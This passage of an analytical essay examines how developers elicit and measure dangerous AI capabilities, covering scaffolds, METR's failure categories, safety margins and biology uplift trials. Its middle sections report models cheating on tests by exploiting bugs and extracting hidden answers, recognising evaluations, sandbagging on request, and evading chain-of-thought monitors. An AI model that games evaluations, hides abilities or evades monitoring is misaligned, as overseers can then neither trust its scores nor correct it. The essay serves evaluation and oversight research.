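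OpenAI's researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add to the biological capability already available in open models, but only slightly. OpenAI considered this when it decided to release the weights.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. They had little training data, with no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. Their scaffolds were simple, and they did not try training the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also did not retrain the rival open models, which makes the rivals look weaker than they are and so errs on the side of caution by overstating what gpt-oss adds.

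Better elicitation would not solve one problem with the comparison to other open models. If every developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, open models can reach High without any single release looking important. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well, but their evidence on absolute risk rests largely on o3, so it is only as reliable as OpenAI's earlier judgment of that model.

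OpenAI also chose the attacker, did the training and interpreted the scores for a model it wanted to release, with SecureBio's tests as a partial outside check. The attacker in the study had only the methods of August 2025, but real attackers can keep the weights and apply methods discovered later. The study is therefore good evidence about what a well-funded group could have done with gpt-oss at the time, but much weaker evidence about what anyone could do with it in 2027. It is still far more informative than the refusal rates that developers of open models had usually reported for their released versions.

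### A skilled person at the keyboard

Automated tests leave out the person who notices that the model has gone wrong and redirects it. A programmer could have told Opus to abandon its four-step plan at the second step. Evaluators can approximate this by letting an expert work with the model, and the two together may score higher than either would alone.

To measure the model's uplift, evaluators also need a comparison group that works without it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends a harmless procedure that resembles a step in a realistic threat model and that almost nobody in the comparison group could complete. It also advises dividing the procedure into parts so that observers can see where people fail.

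### Sorting the failures

In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) recommends keeping a development set of tasks separate from a test set. Evaluators improve prompts, scaffolds and training on the development set, then measure the model on the test set, which they have not used for tuning. If the model does much better on the development set, the evaluators have probably fitted their methods to those tasks. Wallace and colleagues followed the same principle when they held back the professional challenges.

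Somebody then reads every test run that fell short and records why. METR distinguishes three causes, which the file server from earlier can illustrate:

- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. For example, the scaffold cuts off the error message that the model needs in order to correct its exploit.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix. The model repeatedly misunderstands how the server handles memory.
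- **Trade-offs** have a fix that would cause trouble elsewhere. The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but on other tasks it needs that care.

An attentive person without special expertise can usually spot a spurious failure, and such failures tend to recur in the same direction. Evaluators should fix them and rerun the task, even during the final test, or else count the run as a success. They should try to remove real failures on the development set, but leave any that appear in the final test. They may treat trade-offs either way, provided they tried to fix the most important ones beforehand.

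Sorting failures into spurious and real ones can change the result considerably. Suppose 40 of 100 test runs succeed, 25 fail for spurious reasons and 35 fail for real ones. Counting the spurious failures as successes gives 65%, which is too high because some of those runs would have met a real obstacle later. Fixing the spurious problems and rerunning those runs would probably give a figure between 40% and 65%.

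METR's categories also cast some doubt on the hacking results for gpt-oss. In the failed runs, the model misjudged time limits, had trouble with the format of its tools, gave up too soon and guessed. Wallace and colleagues attribute this to weak general ability as an agent. But METR counts simple formatting errors and giving up with tokens to spare as spurious failures, which an evaluator should repair or credit. By that standard, the low scores may partly reflect OpenAI's simple scaffold. However, the problems persisted after extensive training as an agent and further training on similar challenges, which suggests that they were not easy to fix.

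METR calls its recommendations informed guesses, and when it wrote them it had not tested whether the three causes are distinct. The *Autonomy evals guide* estimates that a small, experienced team could follow the guidelines in about a month. It warns that the work is laborious and that misclassified failures can make the result too high or too low.

### When to stop

Under METR's example protocol for evaluations (2024), whether the effort is sufficient depends on whether another team could "rapidly and predictably improve model performance" on the test tasks. Evaluators have to declare that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically, but they don't have to prove that none exists.

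One sign that evaluators have done enough is that success stops rising when they plot it against tokens, rounds of work on the scaffold, or steps of training. When METR tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, results had not clearly levelled off at eight million tokens, so METR raised the budget to 32 million. The time horizon barely changed, which means the smaller budget was probably not what had held Claude Code back.

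The guidelines also let evaluators stop before the curve is flat. Once they have removed the spurious failures and addressed the five main causes of the rest, they may stop even if new types of failure keep appearing. This limits the work, but stopping there doesn't show that the model has reached its ceiling, since new types of failure often appear because the model is getting further.

A flat curve also shows a limit only for the approach that produced it. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds on 300 software problems, all using GPT-4o, an older model without extended reasoning. The best scaffold solved 147 problems, while the five together solved 184. A team that had perfected only the best scaffold could have attributed its failures on the other 37 to the model's limits. Luck probably accounts for some of those 37, because using five scaffolds also gave the model five attempts at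 each problem. Running the best scaffold five times would show how many can be solved through repeated attempts alone.

This is a reason to have more than one team. If two teams each get the model to solve 50 of 100 tasks and 45 are the same, a third team may have little to add. If only 25 are the same, the model can do at least 75, and each team missed 25 of those. METR suggests having a second team try to beat the first team's result after the evaluation. Doing this for several models would also show how often the first team's declaration was wrong.

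### How large a margin?

Even two good teams can't use techniques that nobody has invented yet. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend a safety buffer, where a developer introduces protective measures at a lower capability level than the one it considers dangerous. METR's protocol likewise raises the measured score to account for improvements that outsiders might make before the next evaluation.

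Developers can use the compute-equivalent gain to estimate the size of the buffer. The checklist *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends running the same tests on smaller models to see how scores grow with training compute. Suppose a developer finds that each tenfold increase in compute adds ten points, and its new model scores 62% against an indicative threshold of 70%. A later improvement with a gain of 5 would add about 7 points (ten times the base-10 logarithm of 5), bringing the score to 69%, just below the threshold. A gain of 20 would add about 13 points, bringing it to 75%. Since Davidson and colleagues found many gains above 20, this developer shouldn't treat 62% as safely below the threshold.

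The calculation depends on a straight-line trend and on gains measured in 2023. Eli and Joel tried to predict how such gains would develop in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, but they warn that their forecast contains a lot of guesswork. A developer can at least check its own record by retesting each released model after six or twelve months with the best tools then available. If past scores rose by 15 points in that time, a margin of eight points is too small.

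Safety margins can also disappear as models improve. METR's 2024 protocol suggested that a model that could only manage tasks shorter than about an hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in training. The best models have since completed AISI hacking tasks far longer than an hour, so developers can no longer rely on that rule and have to argue from the threat model.

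### Does elicitation have an end?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) acknowledges that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, so there is no clear point at which elicitation should stop. If so, a developer can't claim to have measured the model's maximum performance, and a critic can always ask for more elicitation.

A release decision only requires an estimate of what the people in the threat model could achieve. Google DeepMind therefore aims for the effort "a motivated bad actor would carry out". It thinks that routinely doing more would probably be too conservative, and that the extra work would be better used to improve safety elsewhere. But a developer that only matches the effort it expects from attackers has no safety margin if it has underestimated them.

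The objection still applies to open-weight models, because Wallace and colleagues could specify an attacker's budget but not what an attacker will be able to do with it in two years.

### Whose ability does the score measure?

An evaluator who works hard on a model may face the complaint that the score reflects the evaluator's skill. *AI4AI at Test-Time* partly supports this. The quality of a scaffold depended mainly on how capable its builder was and how much effort it put in. The builder worked out the structure of the task once and wrote it into the scaffold, which a weaker model could then follow. A high score with such a scaffold is weak evidence of what the weaker model could have worked out alone.

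For a misuse decision, it often doesn't matter that the scaffold's builder contributed to the result. Software can be copied, so a novice may be able to download a scaffold that he could never have written. Evaluators should exclude the builder's contribution only if the attacker could neither build nor obtain anything similar. A scaffold that contains the solution to one test is useless to an attacker, and held-out tasks should expose it.

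The complaint is harder to answer for training, since enough of it might teach a model something it could not do before. Research on reasoning suggests that training often makes existing abilities more reliable. Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (2026), in *NeuReasoner*, cite findings that models without reinforcement learning already produce the same lines of reasoning as trained ones, if sampled enough times. They also switched off the trained thinking mode in Qwen3 models and guided them through problems with prompts alone. With the larger models, this matched or beat the thinking mode on arithmetic, programming and some kinds of probabilistic reasoning. Prompting did worse on tasks that involve risk-taking and decisions under uncertainty, so it may miss abilities that training brings out.

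An attacker cares how much data and expertise the training takes, not whether it taught the model to write exploits or raised its success rate from one in 10,000 attempts to one in two. If a few hundred public examples are enough, the developer should treat the ability as the model's own when making release decisions. If the training takes a secret dataset and a team of specialists, the people able to provide those may not have needed the model in the first place.

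METR advises running the whole procedure on an older reference model too, which helps to separate skills the training supplied from skills the model already had. If the same training gives an old and supposedly harmless model the same dangerous skill, the training probably supplied most of it, and the new model adds little to the risk. In that case, the developer may have judged the old model harmless after too little elicitation.

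## Can a result be trusted if the model cheats, recognises the test or holds back?

Better tools and further training help to measure a model only if it attempts the task as the evaluators set it. A model may instead cheat, which raises its score if nobody notices and can lower it too far if somebody does. It may recognise the test, which can raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. It may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, which always makes the score too low.

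### Cheating

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for whatever the scoring program accepts. If the program also accepts something easier than a real solution, the model may learn to look for that instead, which researchers call reward hacking. In the file-server task, for example, the model might find the password in a log that the testers forgot to delete. The program would record a success even though the model had not broken into anything.

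When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

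METR wanted to estimate Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long people take, that Sol completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR normally counts a run with cheating as a failure, but this time it also reported results under two other rules.

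| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement, and 270 hours is far outside the range in which its tasks are reliable.

The scoring rule alone can produce such a spread, as this invented example shows. A model makes ten runs at each of four task lengths, and the last three columns give its success rate under each rule.

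| Time a person needs | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheating runs | Cheating fails | Cheating dropped | Cheating succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 9 | 1 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 8 hours | 6 | 1 | 3 | 60% | 86% | 90% |
| 32 hours | 2 | 1 | 7 | 20% | 67% | 90% |
| 128 hours | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10% | 33% | 80% |

Testers can estimate the horizon by plotting each success rate against task length on a logarithmic scale, joining the points with straight lines and finding where the line crosses 50%. The horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and 64 hours if the testers drop runs with cheating. If cheating counts as success, the line never falls to 50%, so the horizon is beyond 128 hours and the testers can only extrapolate.

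Dropping the runs in which the model cheated leaves only three runs at each of the two longest task lengths. If one of the two honest successes at 32 hours had been a failure, the estimate would fall from 64 hours to about 21. METR likewise had no data left for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why its interval reaches 11,400 hours. Dropping runs may also overstate the model's ability if it cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard.

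Counting cheating as failure probably understates a model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have succeeded without it. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web, it found that a multi-agent version had reached 11 answers in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and eight of the 11 answers were still correct. Repairing a task and rerunning it is better than any of the three rules, though a model like Sol might find another loophole.

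Cheating can also be evidence of a different ability. Sol's exploits were little evidence of its skill at the assigned programming, but they did show that it could attack the software around it. An evaluator interested in cybersecurity should record this ability separately, especially since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face a few weeks later while trying to cheat on a test.

Although the horizons were unusable, METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research, and that it did not meet the Critical threshold for AI Self-improvement. METR based this on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This evidence is reasonable for a threshold as distant as fully automated research, but it would be much weaker for a model close to a threshold, because you can't tell from a trend that a model has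 departed from it.

Test designers can reduce what a model gains by cheating. In one of the hacking tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model has to retrieve a secret from the target, and a second model then checks whether the first used the intended vulnerability. Other shortcuts are harder to foresee. In a biology test, the model had to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions worked out that only one would, because the name of a setting in the test environment contained "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test, partly for this reason.

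Some models cheat far more often than others. The security company Gray Swan found reward hacking in 0.8% of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% of its tests of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. However, METR warns that if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, they may have learned to evade detection.

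*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives tentative evidence that telling a model it is being tested can change how often it cheats. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

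### Recognising the test

Evaluators usually measure evaluation awareness by having a second model read the chain of thought and count how often the tested model mentions a test. This misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down. Anthropic therefore also uses an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the investigator reviews each transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears to have shaped a concrete choice.

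The table gives recent figures from the Astra card, which includes tests by Apollo Research, and from cheema's account of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2.

| Test | What evaluators counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage | Reasoning that mentions being evaluated | GPT-6 Astra 41.1%, or 50.6% at maximum effort; GPT-5.5 27.7% |
| OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding work | Reasoning that shows awareness of a test | GPT-6 Astra 9.6%; GPT-5.6 Sol 2.8% |
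| Anthropic's automated behavioural audits | Internal activity linking awareness to a choice | Mythos 5.2 43%; Opus 5.5 36%; Mythos 5.1 35%; Opus 5 32% |

The rows measure different things, so readers can't use them to rank OpenAI's models against Anthropic's. Astra's rate alone ranges from about 10% to 50%, depending on the test and the effort setting. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures across 37 open models and found a significant correlation in only one of the 15 pairs of measures.

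Models' awareness of being tested seems to be growing when measured the same way. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that spoken awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also describes a large increase after reinforcement learning that aimed only at capability. The GPT-6.2 Astra card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports even more signs of awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI says that stronger models more easily notice synthetic data or inconsistent replies from simulated tools. A newer generation of models may therefore recognise a test environment that the previous one took for real.

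The rise in test awareness is clearer than its effect on behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar moments of real use. The test checks whether an agent respects a warning or restriction it meets while working. All six models behaved worse in the test than in real use, by between 10 and 37 percentage points, although models might be expected to behave better when they suspect a test.

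Hsu and Arnesen think the models often misunderstood what the test was for. Infobae reports that the models succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. To check the cause, Hsu and Arnesen changed the prompt. Stating that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

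In other experiments, simply telling models about the evaluation was enough to change their behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values influence their answers, found that doing so greatly reduced the bias in almost all of them. The safest reading is that awareness of a test can change how a model behaves, and that the direction of the change depends on the model and on what it believes the testers want.

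However, all these experiments measure propensity. Capability tests require the model to do its best, which it can still do after recognising the test. Many of them, such as capture-the-flag challenges, are also obviously tests. Awareness lowers the score only if the model also has a reason to do badly and acts on it. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes models that stated in their reasoning that they would underperform but then wrote correct code.

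Apollo's 50.6% figure is therefore no reason to discard half of Astra's capability scores. But it suggests that such a model would often know when to sandbag if it were inclined to.

### Models that hide an ability on purpose

A low score alone can't reveal sandbagging because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) notes, sandbagging is measured against an ability that may be unknown. Researchers get around this by making models underperform on purpose, so that they know the hidden ability.

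In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that frontier models can do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance (recounted in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, 2026). The same year, Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. According to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning largely recovered the hidden ability in those models.

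In both cases the researchers knew which models were underperforming. An evaluator doesn't, so Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set up a contest at AISI. A red team prepared five models. Cedar underperformed on many tasks unless it received a password, and Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. The other three were honest, but two of them had odd habits that might look suspicious, such as switching languages mid-reasoning. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and could compare them with a weaker model it knew to be honest.

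The blue team first spent 160 person-hours without being allowed to train the models. It classified one of the five correctly, suspected all three honest models, and declared only Cedar fit for release. With another 80 hours and permission to train, it classified two correctly. Taylor and colleagues then examined how each check performed.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar, but raised false alarms about honest models |
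| Changing the prompt | Often raised honest models' scores as much as Cedar's |
| Probes that look for deception in internal activity | Pointed to Cedar, but other models' odd habits also set them off |
| Training the model not to refuse | Recovered no hidden ability |
| Training on one correct answer to a different task | Worked on Cedar, which hid abilities broadly, but not on Oak |
| Training on one correct answer to the same task | Recovered the full hidden ability in both |

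The training method in the last row would have exposed Oak too, but the blue team ran out of time to try it on the hacking challenges. The method was still poor at detecting whether a model was holding back. An honest model gained ten points on a science test from the same training, and Oak gained about 35 points although it had been hiding only 13.

These extra gains are much less of a problem for a release decision, because an attacker who can fine-tune the model could get them too, whether or not the model had been holding back. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training for removing sandbagging rather than detecting it.

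The result may not hold for a frontier reasoning model. Cedar and Oak both came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an older model without extended reasoning, and the tests had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals. Someone must also supply a correct demonstration, which may be impossible for the tasks that matter most at the Critical level, because nobody has yet done some of them.

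Jang and colleagues later trained models to resist reinforcement learning meant to elicit their abilities, although training on worked examples quickly recovered the suppressed abilities. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) gives auditors a way to find where a model withholds an ability, but acknowledges that a bad actor could use the same knowledge to make sandbagging harder to undo.

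A check that takes less work comes from clinical psychology, where it helps identify patients who exaggerate memory problems. On a test with four options per question, a person who knows nothing gets about 25 out of 100 right by guessing. Someone who gets only ten right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this check on small models told to underperform, and found that they favoured certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers. The check also misses any model that underperforms but still scores well above chance, and a drop from 85% to 70% is enough to get below many thresholds.

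### What OpenAI found in Astra

In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues thought basic monitoring would probably catch sandbagging, because models at the time tended to write out their plans to do it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in the Astra card that this protection had become much weaker.

OpenAI told Astra and Sol to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor then read their reasoning, without seeing the instruction, and looked for signs of sandbagging in the questions they had deliberately got wrong. When OpenAI also told the models to evade detection, the monitor caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging but less than 11% of Astra's. On a programming test, it caught none of Astra's. (Sol did not sandbag on that test even when told to.)

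The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring system did no better. It has access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning, yet it caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on the multiple-choice questions. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

One reason is that Astra has unusual control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI gave models arbitrary rules for their reasoning, such as alternating between capital and lower-case letters. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed its rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra also writes shorter chains of thought than Sol, and sometimes none, so a monitor has less to read.

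Astra can apparently conceal a decision to answer wrongly, which takes little thought, but not a long calculation. When OpenAI asked it to solve a hard maths problem in secret while doing a programming task, a monitor with full access noticed every time. This limit is rising, however. AISI estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for Sol, though it cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra is better still at evading reasoning monitors in some tests.

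The chain of thought is still worth reading because it can show that a model found the answer in a leaked file, misread the task or gave up early. Evaluators should take seriously any plan to underperform that they find there, but they can conclude much less from the absence of one than they could a year earlier.

### Has an ordinary model done this?

Sol cheated without being told to, and Astra mentioned tests without being told to look for them. But the evidence on sandbagging comes almost entirely from models that researchers trained or told to underperform. The nearest exception is a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues, which *Below-Chance Blindness* cites as evidence of strategic underperformance that arose spontaneously, though Taylor and colleagues point out that the study used specially crafted scenarios.

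OpenAI's results fit this pattern. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag and mentioned that its reasoning was being monitored, but didn't ask it to hide anything, the monitor caught about as much sandbagging as before. Astra concealed its sandbagging only when told to. In a separate hacking test, however, Astra wrote much less reasoning once it knew about the monitor and evaded it more often, although nobody had asked it to.

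Models will probably keep getting better at sandbagging, even if they don't become more inclined to do it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that models with stronger reasoning and instruction-following underperform more readily on request. If a developer's monitors can't catch sandbagging, a lack of alerts isn't evidence that it never happens. For now, the main reason to think ordinary models don't sandbag is that they have no known motive.

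### Setting an upper bound

The Preparedness Framework proposes an elicitation method against sandbagging, and fine-tuning on correct demonstrations is the best candidate. A developer could test it by hiding an ability in a copy of the new model and checking whether the fine-tuning restores it. A successful test would show only that the method works on that model against the kind of sandbagging the developer introduced.

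The framework's alternative is a conservative upper bound, and OpenAI already calculates something similar for refusals. Astra scored 63% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, well below the indicative threshold of 80%. But it often declined to answer fully, and counting every refusal as a success raised its score to 90%, which OpenAI treated as above the threshold. This works because OpenAI can identify refusals, whereas a sandbagging model's deliberate wrong answers look like genuine mistakes.

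To allow for deliberate wrong answers, evaluators could add to the model's score the largest drop that their own checks fail to catch. Astra lowered its accuracy by about 16 points when asked to, and the monitors missed most of it. Adding 16 points in the earlier example, where a model scores 62% against a threshold of 70%, would give an upper bound of 78%. This margin could be too small, because a different instruction might have produced a larger drop that also went unnoticed.

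They could also predict the score from other results. Suppose that earlier models' scores on the laboratory test closely followed their general ability in science and programming, and that the new model's general results predict a score of 71%, give or take six points. The upper bound would then be 77%, whatever the model actually scored. The model could lower this bound only by underperforming on the general tests as well, and the developer could check those results against the model's everyday work. The prediction would still be too low if the earlier models had been hiding the same ability, or if the new model had improved abruptly in this one area.

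Neither bound would show that the model that scored 62% is below the threshold, so its developer should apply the safeguards for the higher level. A model that scored 20% would stay below the threshold even with 16 points added. It would still have to pass the prediction test, because a model hiding most of its ability could also score 20%.

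## How is capability measured when the threshold concerns help given to people?

Two of OpenAI's High thresholds depend on what people achieve with a model's help. In biology, those people are novices who want to make a known weapon, and in AI research they are OpenAI's own staff. An automated test alone can't show whether a model meets either threshold, because even when the model performs at its best, the test doesn't measure how much it helps people.

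### From test score to uplift

Suppose a model can solve 90% of the problems a novice runs into in a laboratory when an expert describes them. The novice describes them well enough 60% of the time and carries out good advice correctly half the time. He therefore overcomes 27% of his problems with the model (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5). If he could overcome 20% with a search engine, the uplift is seven percentage points.

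Suppose a newer model solves 99% of the problems that experts describe. If nothing else changes, the novice overcomes about 30% and the uplift is ten points. But if the newer model also handles vague questions better, so that 80% of the novice's descriptions are good enough, he overcomes about 40% and the uplift is 20 points. A test written by experts would show the same nine-point improvement in both cases.

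*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured part of this chain using eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks done on a computer. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert results, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet. However, the models alone often did better than novices using them, so a novice might get better results on computer-based work by leaving the whole task to the model.

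A large ratio can also come from a low starting point. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post critical of the study, gives accuracies of 5% without the models and 17% with them. That is a gain of 12 percentage points, and the novices still got most of the answers wrong. (The two rounded figures give a ratio of 3.4, so the study presumably calculated its 4.16 in some other way.)

OpenAI defines its High threshold as meaningful help to a novice compared with the tools of 2021, but doesn't specify whether to measure that help as a ratio or in percentage points, or how much is enough. Doubling a success rate of 0.1% adds one success per 1,000 attempts, while doubling a rate of 10% adds 100, and a reasonable person could call only the second meaningful.

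### Why OpenAI treats its models as High in biology

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even without safeguards, its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in biology. Its tests at the time, described in the system cards for o1 and other models, covered the information someone would need at each of five stages of creating a biological threat. On 17 July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, which can use tools to carry out tasks, as High and called this a precaution.

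OpenAI made the same decision about Astra in September 2026. OpenAI assumes that a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices. This skill includes tacit knowledge, which people usually learn by doing the work or from a colleague who has done it. Four automated tests cover this area.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
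|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments, with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The thresholds are based on human experts' answers. For the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI took the most common expert answer to each question and scored those answers. For the other three, it used roughly the score that 80% of experts fail to beat. The groups were small, with 36 virologists for the first test, 19 scientists for the second and 12 for the last. In a group of 12, the scores of two or three people largely determine such a threshold.

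Astra passed three of the four tests. OpenAI believes two of those three may be saturated, meaning they no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones, and is considering retiring them. A test can saturate well below 100% if the questions that models still miss are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key.

These tests can still rule out High capability in a weak model, because a model that can't find the error in a written protocol is unlikely to help a beginner find it at the bench. They can't rule it out for Astra, but they also don't prove that a novice with Astra would succeed. OpenAI therefore treats Astra as High without claiming proof, and says that studies in real laboratories may eventually change this conclusion.

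Wrongly restricting a model mainly harms people with legitimate questions. By one measure, this harm is small. On harmless biology prompts, Astra avoided unnecessary refusals 97.8% of the time, compared with 98.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguards also withhold some laboratory help that has both harmless and harmful uses, although vetted organisations can apply for wider access. Wrongly clearing a model could contribute to thousands of deaths, so it seems better to err on the side of caution.

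However, it makes the rating less informative. ChatGPT agent and Astra have the same biology rating, although OpenAI released them 14 months apart. Knowing how much the risk grew in that time requires evidence of how much the models help people.

### A trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). That summer, the non-profit Active Site tested how much such models help beginners in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the study as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind. Earlier public studies of hands-on work had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks.

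The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together represent making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocols, and the list of available materials included irrelevant ones. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked.

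The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block some answers. Firewalls kept the other group from using AI. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group produced them.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The difference was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, but that is one favourable result among several comparisons.

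Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) and 2.62, and about an 86% probability that AI helps at all. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

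The AI group also got further before failing. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. This may matter outside a trial, where someone who has reached a late step after eight weeks can keep going.

### What the null result shows

The trial was too small for success rates as low as those observed. Before it began, the organisers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. According to Hong and colleagues, the success rates forecast in that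 companion study were 12% without AI and 27% with it.

At the observed success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which for the internet group would mean an increase from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI provided no uplift, but better evidence against the very large uplift that test scores might have suggested.

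Whether the remaining range is reassuring depends on how many people would try. If 1,000 novices attempted something as hard as the core tasks, a 6.6% success rate would mean 66 successes, and multiplying that rate by 1.4 would add about 26. If only ten tried, the same increase would add about 0.26 successes on average. The number of attempts has to come from the threat model, because the trial can't measure it.

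The participants also used the models lightly. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 40% never uploaded an image. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, less than a third of the smallest budget AISI allowed for a single attempt at a task. Participants who used more tokens did not do noticeably better at cell culture, so more use alone might not have helped. But the participants had four hours of training in how to use AI, and a determined attacker might learn to use it much better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

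The comparison with OpenAI's threshold is also inexact. The control group had the 2025 internet, which may be more useful than the 2021 internet, and this would make the uplift look too small. Unlike a real novice in 2021, they could read forums but not post questions on them, which would make the uplift look too large. Neither group had to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. According to GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, nobody yet knows whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate the real-world effect.

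### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

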